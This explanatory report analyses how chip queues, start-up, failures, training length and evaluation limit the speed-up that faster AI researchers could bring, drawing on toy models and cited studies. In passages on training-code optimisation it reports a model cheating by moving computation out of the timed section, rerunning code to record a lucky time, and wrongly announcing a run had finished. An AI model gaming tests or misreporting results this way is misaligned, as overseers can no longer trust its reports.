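*Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, which describes an earlier toy model, raises a concern about leaving out such routes. In that model, research projects are randomly generated lists of tasks, and finishing a project makes some tasks faster or newly possible. Progress usually grew exponentially or faster, even when research could never speed up a substantial fraction of the tasks. It reports this as a surprise, because Amdahl's law seemed to predict that progress would take off only once almost every task could improve. It also reports a suspicion that the results depended on hidden assumptions about how the projects were generated.

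The results of such models depend heavily on which tasks are assumed to depend on others. In *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (2025), a simulated research and development project took 72 weeks when its tasks could run in parallel and 171 when each had to wait for the one before. The sequential project took longer even though its average task was held up less and so took 25.6 weeks rather than 47.9. If modellers have to guess the dependencies in AI research, their guess may largely determine the speed-up they find.

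### When results change the plan

Some AI research systems already plan their work with graphs. *Project2Task* (2026) divides a large research project into smaller tasks for AI systems and assumes that the dependencies contain no loops, so the tasks can be put in a workable order. *AutoResearch* (2026) starts independent tasks at the same time once their prerequisites are complete, and updates its record of the project after each result. *DAGLoop* (2026) links research decisions to experiments. Before each experiment, it specifies what to measure and how to judge the result.

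A graph drawn at the start of a project soon goes out of date. Even on Kelley and Walker's chemical plant, about 40% of the plan changed after design revisions and a decision to have duPont do most of the work it had meant to subcontract. According to *Parallel Computing*, scheduling from a graph is not very useful when a program creates its tasks as it runs. Research is similar, because the result of one experiment often determines the next experiment.

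Many of the tasks also contribute nothing to the final result. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) describes a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tried around 700 changes over about two days to speed up the training of a small language model, and kept about 20. A graph of only the steps that contributed to the final model would leave out 97% of the experiments. In an interview quoted in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas says that changes that help small models can hurt large ones, and that people have long lists of ideas but find it very hard to decide which to pursue.

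When an idea might fail, a team has to decide how much work to do before it knows whether the idea works. In the ten-task project, suppose there is an even chance that the small runs will show the method doesn't work. At human speed, the team finds out on day 11, after spending seven days on the data pipeline. It could avoid this risk by building the pipeline only after the analysis, but if the method works, the medium run would then start a week later. At ten times human speed, waiting for the analysis delays the medium run by only 19 hours. Faster researchers can therefore do more of their thinking in sequence without much delay, and waste less of it on ideas that fail.

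Faster thinking can also change which test a team should do first. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* discusses whether to start with the easiest, hardest or quickest step of a project when any step may fail. If either of two independent tests could rule out an idea, the team will on average get an answer sooner by starting with the one that has the higher chance of ruling it out per day spent. For example, a two-day training run might have a 30% chance of ruling the idea out, and a theoretical check that takes five days of human thinking might have a 20% chance. The run should come first at human speed, but at ten times human speed the check takes half a day, so it should come first and may make the run unnecessary.

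Critical paths are also harder to use when durations are uncertain. Kelley and Walker wanted to extend their method to applied research, where nobody knows in advance how long a job will take, but they couldn't find a satisfactory way to measure how critical such a job is. Projects also take longer on average than a schedule built from average durations. The medium run has to wait for two branches that take 12 and 11 days. If each is equally likely to finish two days early or two days late, independently of the other, the medium run starts on day 12.75 on average instead of day 12, because an early finish on one branch doesn't help when the other is late.

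Projects can also involve rework, which a graph without loops can show only as extra tasks. Suppose that each time the team analyses the medium run, it has a one-in-three chance of finding a fault in the data and having to rebuild the pipeline and repeat the run. Each repeat adds 15 days at human speed, ten of them thinking. With an average of half a repeat, the project takes 39.5 days on average and its ceiling rises to 1.93. If the team instead finds the fault when it evaluates the large model, and has to return to the analysis of the medium run, each repeat adds 13 days, 11 of them waiting. With the same one-in-three chance, the ceiling falls to 1.64. An AI researcher that caught such a fault before the large run began would save those 11 days of waiting at any thinking speed.

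## What sets the length of an experiment

The examples so far have used fixed waits, such as the sixteen hours for the learning-rate experiment. Those hours include queueing for chips, starting the job, recovering from any failures, training, and evaluating the result. More chips shorten the queue, but they also make start-up slower and failures more frequent, and a training run has a minimum length no matter how many chips it uses.

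### Waiting for chips

Researchers at a company usually share a cluster, a large group of connected chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A scheduling program starts each job once enough chips are free. Researchers have to wait because jobs arrive in bunches and vary in length. If jobs arrived at regular intervals and all took the same time, the cluster could be busy all day without anyone waiting. A backlog clears only as fast as the cluster's spare capacity allows. Going from 90% busy to 95% busy halves that capacity, so a backlog takes about twice as long to clear.

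Kunkerkar (2026), in *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters*, adapts a standard formula to this problem. Suppose a cluster has room for $k$ jobs at once, the average job takes $S$ hours, and jobs use a fraction $\rho$ of the capacity. If jobs arrive at random and their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short jobs and a few very long ones), the average wait is

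$$C(k,\rho)\,\frac{S}{k(1-\rho)},$$

where $C(k,\rho)$ is the chance that a new job finds every place taken. The table applies this to jobs that average twelve hours.

| Capacity in use | Average wait with one place | Average wait with ten places |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 2 days | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 4.5 days | 8 hours |
| 95% | 9.5 days | 20 hours |
| 99% | 50 days | 5 days |

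Faster thinking can lengthen the queue. If researchers sharing the ten places at 80% capacity submit 10% more jobs, the cluster becomes 88% busy and the average wait rises from 2.5 hours to about six. With 25% more jobs there would be no spare capacity, and the queue would grow until the researchers slowed down. The cycle formula treats $w$ as fixed, so it overestimates the gain for a team that speeds up its thinking without adding chips.

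The queueing formula predicts how waits grow better than it predicts how long they are. In Kunkerkar's tests on Kueue, a widely used queueing system, it overestimated the waits by a factor of 2.3 to 18.

Waits vary widely between clusters. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) followed 7,399 jobs over ten days in 2024 on a Princeton University cluster with 319 GPUs. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one GPU and two days for jobs that needed several. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 28,000 training jobs over a week at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The typical wait was about 100 seconds, though some jobs waited several hours. Chemists and engineers used most of the Princeton cluster, so the ByteDance figures are probably a better guide to AI companies.

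Much of the wait at Princeton was avoidable. The GPUs used 29% of their computing capacity on average, because each job reserved whole GPUs and half of the single-GPU jobs used less than 5% of theirs. Users also had to estimate how long their jobs would run, and only about a fifth of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual time, so the scheduler couldn't fit jobs together well. An AI researcher could reduce the wait by predicting run times better or packing several small experiments onto one chip.

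A job's priority can affect how long it waits more than its size does. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, a 2019 study of Microsoft's clusters, found that larger jobs were somewhat more likely to wait. In one group's share of the chips, 25% of jobs on more than four GPUs waited at least ten minutes, compared with 10% of single-GPU jobs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found the opposite at Acme, a private datacenter for developing language models. Evaluation jobs were the smallest and shortest but waited longest, because Acme reserved most of its chips for large training runs and researchers submitted evaluations in low-priority batches.

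Submitting many jobs at once can itself cause long waits. On the French supercomputer Jean Zay, bursts of jobs accounted for most of the long waits, according to *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026). AI researchers that plan dozens of experiments in a few minutes would produce such bursts all the time. A company could keep the queues short by leaving more chips idle, but that is expensive. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) report that Meta kept its two research clusters 83% and 85% busy on average, and that any downtime caused excessive queueing.

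### Start-up and failures

Once a job has its chips, it must load its software, connect the machines and read in the model before training can begin. At ByteDance, jobs on more than 100 GPUs typically took six or seven minutes from submission to the start of training, and some took over fifteen. No machine can start until every machine is ready. In a job on 1,440 servers, most installed their software within a minute, but all had to wait for one that took 92 seconds.

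A few minutes of start-up time hardly matter in an overnight run unless the job has to start many times. One ByteDance job on 4,864 GPUs fully started up 26 times in 21 hours, including ten times for debugging. At seven minutes each, those start-ups would have taken about three of the 21 hours. Li and colleagues roughly halved start-up time, partly by saving the installed software after the first start so later starts could reuse it.

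Larger jobs also fail more often, because a fault in one chip can stop all of them. Kokolis and colleagues found that jobs on eight GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, while jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours. They projected 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs. To avoid starting again from the beginning, researchers regularly save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint. A failure then costs the restart time, $u$, plus on average half the interval between checkpoints, $c/2$. If failures come every $M$ hours on average and saving takes no time, the share of time that goes into useful training is about

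$$1 - \frac{u + c/2}{M}.$$

If a training run saves a checkpoint every hour and takes ten minutes to restart after a failure, twelve hours of training would take about 13 hours on 1,024 GPUs and about 19 on 16,384. More frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in each failure, although saving them can slow training.

About 40% of jobs at Acme failed, most often because of programming errors or oversights such as missing files, which usually stopped a job within minutes. Hardware and network faults caused only 11% of failures, but the jobs they stopped had used 82% of the GPU time lost to failures. At first, people took turns on call to restart long training runs, including at night. Acme then built a system that uses a language model to diagnose failures and restarts the job automatically if the hardware was at fault. Its developers estimated, without a rigorous test, that it cut manual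 intervention by about 90%.

### The shortest possible training run

Each adjustment to a model during training is called a step, and the training program works it out from a batch of text. The next step starts from the adjusted model, so the steps can't happen at the same time. If a run needs $n$ steps and each takes $t$ seconds, training takes

$$n \times t$$

seconds. Adding chips can reduce either factor, but only up to a point.

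A larger batch can reduce the number of steps. The program estimates the best adjustment by averaging over the batch, and a larger batch gives a more accurate average. Once the estimate is fairly accurate, though, more text barely improves it. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, published in 2018, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described the trade-off with the formula

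$$n = n_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right),$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $n_{\min}$ is the number of steps needed with an enormous batch, and $B_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical batch size. At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. Far below it, doubling the batch nearly halves the steps. Far above it, doubling the batch mostly doubles the computation.

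Suppose the learning-rate experiment has a critical batch size of one million tokens and needs at least 10,000 steps at any batch size. With a batch of one million tokens, it takes 20,000 steps and processes 20 billion tokens. Increasing the batch to four million tokens reduces the run to 12,500 steps but increases the total processed to 50 billion tokens. McCandlish and colleagues also found that the critical batch size grows during training, so a team can use larger batches later in a run.

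The time per step has a minimum too. Chips can divide the calculations in a step, but they have to exchange results before the next step begins. Signals take time to travel between chips, and a model's layers must run in order, so many exchanges can't overlap. In a run at Acme on 2,048 GPUs, a redesign that reduced the time chips spent waiting for one another made training about 16% faster.

In the learning-rate experiment, suppose each step with the one-million-token batch takes 2 seconds of calculation and 0.16 seconds of communication. The 20,000 steps then take the original twelve hours. If extra chips divide the calculation perfectly and communication time stays the same, the training times are as follows.

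| Chips | Batch of 1 million tokens | Batch of 4 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 12 hours | 28 hours |
| 4 times as many | 3.7 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 16 times | 1.6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 64 times | 64 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 256 times | 56 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Unlimited | 53 minutes | 33 minutes |

Even with unlimited chips and an enormous batch, the run would take 27 minutes (10,000 steps at 0.16 seconds each). Real clusters would be slower than the table shows, because communication usually takes longer with more chips and each chip runs less efficiently when it has less work.

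The first few increases in chip count add relatively few chip-hours. With the smaller batch, sixteen times as many chips make the run 7.6 times faster, using about twice as many chip-hours. Cutting the run to 40 minutes takes 256 times as many chips and about fourteen times as many chip-hours. If queueing and evaluation still took two hours each, the turnaround would fall from sixteen hours to 4.7, and the ceiling on the cycle's speed-up would rise from 1.5 to 2.7. But a job that needs 256 times as many chips would probably wait longer in the queue.

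Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph applied similar reasoning to the largest training runs in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, a 2024 analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. They estimated that if a company had three months to train a model, moving data between and within chips would leave much of the hardware idle above about $10^{28}$ arithmetic operations. Above about $10^{31}$, the run would be infeasible even if the company tolerated idle hardware. They noted that larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, might raise these limits considerably. Companies have so far reached larger scales partly by training for longer, and Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

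Both the minimum number of steps and the time per step can be reduced. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight GPUs. A baseline program took 35.9 minutes, and by December 2025 the best human entry took 2.1 minutes. The contestants achieved this seventeen-fold reduction through better methods and code, without additional chips.

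### Learning from long tasks

Reinforcement learning can make each step much longer. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training program makes the actions that led to good grades more likely. If the task is to fix a bug in a large piece of software, the model may need to read files, run tests and revise its work for hours before there is anything to grade.

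If a run needs 500 rounds of attempts and updates, and each round takes ten minutes, the run takes three and a half days. If the tasks get harder and each round takes two hours, it takes six weeks. More chips let the model make more attempts at the same time, but each attempt still takes two hours. Faster chips or software can shorten an attempt by letting the model write faster, but they don't shorten the time it spends waiting for the programs it runs.

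Attempts also vary widely in length, and a round that waits for all of them lasts as long as the slowest. Engineers can avoid much of this delay by updating the model from whichever attempts have finished while others continue. *AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system built this way, AReaL, made training on search tasks three to five times faster. The drawback is that some attempts come from older versions of the model. However the updates are scheduled, the model can't learn from an attempt until that attempt has been graded.

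The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI progress hasn't slowed more, given that training on longer tasks takes more computation. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Sean Goedecke suggests that companies may be getting far more out of their chips, largely by fixing bugs, and that models may have improved through traits such as persistence that need little extra training. He also doubts that people can judge whether progress has slowed. His explanations concern the amount of computation, which companies can increase by adding chips or using them more efficiently. Neither shortens a two-hour attempt at a task, so serial time could still become a problem as tasks get longer.

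### Testing the result

Evaluation can be quick. At Acme, testing a small language model on a set of short programming problems took just under four minutes. The GPU was idle for about half of that time, first while the model and the problems loaded and then while another processor checked the programs the model had written. Some other tests took up to half an hour to grade, either because they ran many programs or because they sent answers to another model for grading. Acme ran around 60 sets of tests on each version of a model.

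A company with enough chips can run the tasks in an evaluation at the same time, but the evaluation still can't finish before the longest task does. Suppose an evaluation consists of 100 software projects that would each take a person a forty-hour week. A model that works ten times as fast needs four hours for each. The evaluation takes four hours if the company has enough chips to run all 100 projects at once, and 40 hours if it can run only ten at a time. If the company also wants five attempts at each project to average out luck, running ten at a time takes more than eight days.

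Some tasks involve waiting. Testing whether a new model could carry out the learning-rate experiment would take at least twelve hours even if the model thought instantly, because it would have to wait for its training runs. Researchers who want AI to do longer research projects will need longer tests to measure its improvement, unless they can find short tests that predict success on long projects.

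### Lengths measured in automated research

In Safdar and Saadeldin's *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a language model was the sole researcher designing an image-recognition system. It chose an experiment, changed the code, submitted a job to a shared cluster and had to wait for the result before trying the next idea. It submitted about 150 jobs in ten weeks. Excluding jobs that failed within minutes, the median run took about two and a half hours and the longest about six days.

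Safdar and Saadeldin estimate that queueing and training took roughly 90% of the ten weeks, an average of about ten hours per job. Most of that time must have been training. The jobs used one or two GPUs each and about 2,400 GPU-hours altogether, so they ran for at least 1,200 of the roughly 1,500 hours of waiting. Queueing could still often be the longest part of a cycle, as they describe it, because a few runs of several days account for much of the training time. The team skipped the full-length test of the agent's final design because it would have taken another week and the improvement was small.

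Other automated researchers run much shorter experiments because people set a fixed time limit. Si and colleagues gave each experiment on a small language model 25 minutes of training, partly to keep runs similar in length. Their system tested 80 ideas at a time for ten rounds, so the rounds of training added up to a little over four hours. Testing the ideas one by one would have taken about two weeks.

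Karpathy's program *AutoResearch* allows five minutes of training per experiment, not counting start-up. He expected about twelve experiments an hour, which leaves no time for start-up or thinking, so the real rate should be lower if the experiments run one after another. According to Fortune (2026), his agent tried 700 changes in two days of continuous running. That is about one every four minutes, so some experiments must have overlapped or stopped early.

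None of these sources measures how long the thinking would have taken a person. The next table therefore assumes either half an hour, which might be enough to change one setting and read the score, or eight hours, as in the learning-rate experiment. It gives the serial speed that reaches half the ceiling, $h/w$. Except in the fourth row, the wait includes only training, so the true speeds would be lower.

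| Experiment | Wait | Speed for half an hour of thinking | Speed for eight hours of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoResearch* | 5 minutes | 6 | 96 |
| Si and colleagues | 25 minutes | 1.2 | 19 |
| Safdar and Saadeldin, median run | 2.5 hours | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Safdar and Saadeldin, average turnaround | 10 hours | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Safdar and Saadeldin, longest run | 6 days | 0.003 | 0.06 |

The speedup from faster thinking depends as much on how much thought an experiment needs as on how long it runs. If thinking is thirty times faster than a human's, a five-minute experiment that needs eight hours of thinking speeds up by a factor of 23. The same experiment with half an hour of thinking speeds up by a factor of less than six, and even unlimited thinking speed could not raise that above seven. Small adjustments are the easiest experiments to automate, but they gain less from faster thinking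 than experiments that need careful design.

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent would have finished the same experiments only about one week sooner if it had thought instantly.

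## Using more thought to make experiments shorter and fewer

That estimate assumes the agent would have run the same experiments. A fast AI researcher could instead use the time spent waiting for each experiment to make the next experiment shorter or unnecessary. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, lists several ways to do this, including running smaller experiments, stopping them early, designing them better and optimising all the software they use.

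### Smaller runs

In the learning-rate experiment, a run with a tenth of the computation would take about 72 minutes on the same chips instead of twelve hours, and the turnaround would fall from sixteen hours to 5.2. But the team mostly cares about larger models, so it has to work out what a small run implies for a large one. Researchers do this with scaling laws, formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as training computation grows. A common form is

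$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b},$$

where $C$ is the computation, $L_\infty$ is the error that no amount of training removes, and researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from small runs.

Such forecasts can be accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But that forecast covered a single training method. Choosing between two methods is harder because which one is better can depend on scale.

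Suppose the current method has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.10$, and a new one has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.08$. The table shows the part of the error that more training could remove, with computation measured in multiples of the smallest run.

| Computation | Current method | New method | Change with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 10% lower |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 6% lower |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1% lower |
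| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 8% higher |

A team that tried only the smallest size would adopt the new method and end up with a worse large model. Testing both methods at the three smaller sizes would show the new method's advantage shrinking, and the six runs together would take about 2% of the computation of one large run. In real results, however, noise could easily hide a 1% difference.

### Stopping early and reusing runs

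Suppose a team wants to compare sixteen settings that would each need a twelve-hour run. It could train all sixteen for 45 minutes, drop the worse half, continue the rest until each has trained for twice as long, and repeat until one run reaches twelve hours. That takes 36 hours of running time instead of 192. If the team has chips for only one run at a time, it finishes in a day and a half instead of eight days. If it can run all sixteen at once, early stopping frees chips for other work but saves no time, because the winning run still takes twelve hours.

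Early results can also mislead. A model's error usually drops soon after the learning rate falls. If the researcher compared her two runs shortly after the rate fell in the first, that run would look better even if the other later overtook it. An AI researcher can check all its runs every few minutes, but it still has to know when an early lead is likely to last.

Runs can also share their early training. The two learning-rate runs are identical until the rate first falls. If it falls after six hours in one and nine in the other, the team can train one model for six hours, save a checkpoint and continue from it with each schedule. The first comparison still takes twelve hours, but it needs 18 hours of running time instead of 24. Any later experiment that starts from the same checkpoint takes only six hours to train, which cuts its turnaround from sixteen hours to ten. This works only for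 changes that begin partway through training, so a new model design usually has to be trained from scratch.

### Catching bugs before launch

Suppose bugs ruin a quarter of overnight runs and the researcher finds out only when the results arrive. She then needs 1.33 runs on average to get a valid result, so her average wait is 21.3 hours instead of 16. If four more hours of checking would cut the failure rate to 5%, the average wait would fall to 16.8 hours. That saves four and a half hours, only slightly more than the checking takes at human speed. A researcher thinking thirty times faster would finish the checking in eight minutes.

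Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Those were product bugs, and research code may fail in other ways. In a case closer to research, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to find the setting responsible, work that the company says would normally have taken two to three days.

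AI researchers can also introduce errors. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a session in which the model mistook a training run's target for its progress and announced that the run had finished. A person noticed the mistake, but a team that accepted the announcement would have evaluated a partly trained model.

### Faster training code

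Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can speed up training code. It gives the model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. Claude Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times as fast, Claude Opus 4.6 made it 34 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

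In some attempts, Mythos Preview cheated by moving the computation into a part of the program that the test didn't time. Anthropic excluded those attempts from the scores. Data Science Dojo, a training company, reports a score of almost 70 for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the 52-fold speedup doesn't mean that the company's own training runs became 52 times shorter. AI companies have already spent years improving their training code. If engineers had made that code 40 times faster than a comparable starting point, reaching 52 would add a factor of only 1.3. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives an example from production, in which discoveries by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent, cut the time to train a language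 model by 1%.

Even a real 52-fold gain would cut the learning-rate experiment's turnaround only to 4.2 hours, because queueing and evaluation would still take four hours. The maximum speed-up from faster thinking would rise from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold.

Anthropic didn't run its automated research tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. METR, which assessed the model before its release, gave it a constrained version of the public contest to train a small language model quickly. The model did much better than earlier Claude models, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. METR also suspected that much real AI research provides sparser feedback than such tests do, and that this feedback takes more resources to get. An AI researcher is much better suited to testing a coding change that takes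 a minute to time than an idea that takes a week to test.

### Choosing experiments that need fewer rounds

Good choices can also reduce the number of sequential rounds, in which a team has to see one set of results before choosing the next experiment. Suppose a team has made 64 changes to its training code, and one of them has made its models worse. Each test has a turnaround of sixteen hours. If the team adds the changes back one at a time, it will need about 32 tests on average, or three weeks. If it first tests the code with half of the changes, it can tell which half contains the fault. By continuing to halve the remaining changes, it finds the fault in six tests, or four days.

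A test that shows only whether the fault is present can at best halve the list, so finding the faulty one among 64 equally likely changes takes at least six tests. More informative tests lower that minimum. If the team could record enough during training to tell eight groups of changes apart, it would need only two tests.

The team could also read the code before running anything. Suppose a careful reading takes 40 hours at human speed and picks out four changes, with a 90% chance that the culprit is among them. The team first tests the code without those four. If the fault disappears, two more tests identify the culprit. If it remains, the team searches the other sixty changes. On average the team needs 3.4 tests, which take 54 hours instead of 96.

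At human speed, the reading takes nearly as long as the 42 hours it saves. At thirty times human speed, it takes 80 minutes, and the team finds the fault about 40 hours sooner.

### How much longer thinking helps

How much a fast researcher gains by thinking longer about each experiment depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose the progress from an experiment grows as $T^a$, where $T$ is the thought that goes into it, in hours at human speed, and $a$ is between 0 and 1. Progress per hour is then

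$$\frac{T^a}{T/s + w}.$$

The rate of progress is highest when the researcher thinks for $\frac{a}{1-a}\,w$ hours of clock time per cycle. This time doesn't depend on thinking speed, so a faster researcher should fill it with more thought instead of rushing to the next experiment. Progress then grows in proportion to $s^a$.

In the learning-rate experiment, eight hours of thinking for sixteen of waiting would be the best split if $a$ were one third. A researcher who thought thirty times faster would then make progress 3.1 times as fast, and one who thought a hundred times faster, 4.6 times. Both are well above the ceiling of 1.5, which assumes that each experiment gets the same eight hours of thought. If $a$ were only 0.1, thinking thirty times faster would give 1.4 times the progress. The formula may also overstate the gains because it has no upper limit, while at some point more thought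 about the same results may add nothing.

One commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post tentatively expected the returns to be "quite harsh". They argued that researchers acquire taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, mostly from experience with experiments. If so, thinking for a month between results gives a researcher more time to use her judgment but does little to improve it. AI researchers could partly get around this by studying the results of every experiment their company has run, whereas a person knows mainly her own and her colleagues'. Greenblatt and Lifland accepted that a company might eventually do all the useful theoretical work before each experiment, but saw no particular reason to think companies were close to that point.

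Some extra effort is also wasted. After finishing one optimisation task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an unusually fast time as its new best. The experiments added no knowledge, and anyone who trusted the record would have had a wrong result.

Anthropic has also tested its models' research judgment more directly. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. It showed each model only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best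 model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human choice left room for improvement, so the study doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the company's researchers. On another 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every decision resembled one of these two sets, at least two thirds of human choices would have to be of the poorer kind for Mythos Preview to win more than half overall. A model can still save experiments without winning most of the time, because a researcher could treat its disagreement as a reason to reconsider before launching an overnight run.

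### Planning instead of experimenting

In *PRIMESCIENTIST*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses part of its budget to decide what to try. One AI agent writes competing research plans, and another carries out the chosen plan and analyses the results. The system favours groups of related plans that have scored well, and does so more strongly as its budget runs out. At the start, it is twice as likely to choose a group scoring 0.8 as one scoring 0.4. It is four times as likely with half the budget left, and about a thousand times as likely with a tenth left.

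Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with Karpathy's AutoResearch, which keeps refining a single line of work. Each system had 1.5 million tokens per task for planning and experiments combined. On twelve tasks that involved rediscovering published AI findings, PrimeScientist scored 10.3% higher on average and made 50.6% fewer attempts, about 13 instead of 27. These results come from a single search per task, and excluding one task reduces the gain in score to about 4%.

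In a set of coding tasks, planning used 38% of the tokens. Those tokens could have gone toward more attempts, so making fewer attempts isn't impressive in itself. A better test is how many attempts each system needed to reach 90% of the other's best score, and PrimeScientist needed fewer on five of six tasks. In repeated searches with a smaller model, PrimeScientist scored almost the same as the other system with 24% fewer attempts.

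Making fewer attempts didn't reliably save time in these tests. The median search on the coding tasks took 34 minutes with either system, although PrimeScientist's average was ten minutes shorter. The saving could be much larger when experiments are slow. If each attempt took sixteen hours and had to wait for the one before, going from 27 attempts to 13 would cut the total from eighteen days to about nine.

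The results suggest that returns to choosing better plans diminish quickly. When the system picked among its plans at random, it still achieved 91% of its usual average score on eight tasks. Planning can also use up too much of a small token budget. On a database task, PrimeScientist did worse than AutoResearch with 250,000 tokens (0.42 against 0.52) and slightly better with a million (0.57 against 0.54).

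### Methods that work only at scale

Most of these savings depend on learning from small or short experiments, and some findings don't carry over to large models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave teams of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to the much larger models in Anthropic's products.

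That is one result, and much of the other evidence is anecdotal. A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post agreed with Sholto Douglas that some changes help small models but hurt large ones. The commenter, who didn't work at a leading AI company, guessed that companies usually test new training methods with at least 1% of the final run's computation.

Another commenter made the stronger objection that researchers could not have developed tool use, reasoning models or training from human feedback by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Such models weren't capable enough to benefit from these techniques, so the experiments would have given no signal. Extrapolating from small runs can't solve this problem, because they show no trend.

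If only large experiments count, the number a company can afford may limit its progress. Davidson defined a near-frontier experiment as one that uses 1% as much computing power as the company's frontier run, meaning its largest training run. The number it can afford is then

$$E = 100 \times \frac{\text{total compute}}{\text{compute of the frontier run}}.$$

Whitfill and Wu cite a press report that in 2024 OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on training. If all the training spending had gone into one frontier run, the research budget would have covered about 33 near-frontier experiments that year. More efficient training methods don't raise this number, because the company can also use them in the frontier run.

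This count weakens Greenblatt and Lifland's argument that computing power had grown ten-million-fold since 2012 without making labour useless. Frontier runs grew too, so the number of near-frontier experiments may hardly have changed.

Davidson himself doubted that near-frontier experiments were a strict limit. Forethought's note says that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in AI software should have slowed. In a later exchange with Greenblatt, Davidson was less sure how much this proved. The number of researchers had grown perhaps a hundredfold over the decade, and he thought their effective contribution might have grown tenfold after allowing for lower average quality and duplicated work. That growth could have kept progress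 going even as the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell.

Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with labour, using data on how four companies changed their mix of the two as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. They measured this as the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a company can largely make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. If it is zero, more labour is useless without more experiments. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted computing power, but −0.10 when they counted near-frontier experiments instead. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

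The second estimate would mean that almost no amount of extra thinking could make up for a shortage of large experiments, but its data are weak. It rests on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, which made the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They also assumed that researchers' skill at learning from runs smaller than the frontier run never changed. If AI researchers could extrapolate from runs a tenth as large as the ones people need, the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments, but data from 2014 to 2024 can't show whether they will be able to.

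### Aiming at a smaller model

Greenblatt replied that a company could also run more near-frontier experiments by lowering the scale it treats as the frontier. It might optimise its methods for a training run of about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, roughly the estimated scale of GPT-4, instead of one a thousand times larger. With the same chips, $E$ would then be a thousand times higher. He estimated that the company would lose the equivalent of a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which didn't seem that bad to him. Davidson agreed that the strategy was plausible.

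Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much faster progress becomes. If work on the smaller model advances $m$ times as fast as work on the larger one, the company makes up a four-year loss in

$$\frac{4}{m - 1}$$

years. At ten times the speed, that takes a little over five months. At three times, it takes two years, and at twice the speed, four. A company with competitors might not be willing to wait that long.

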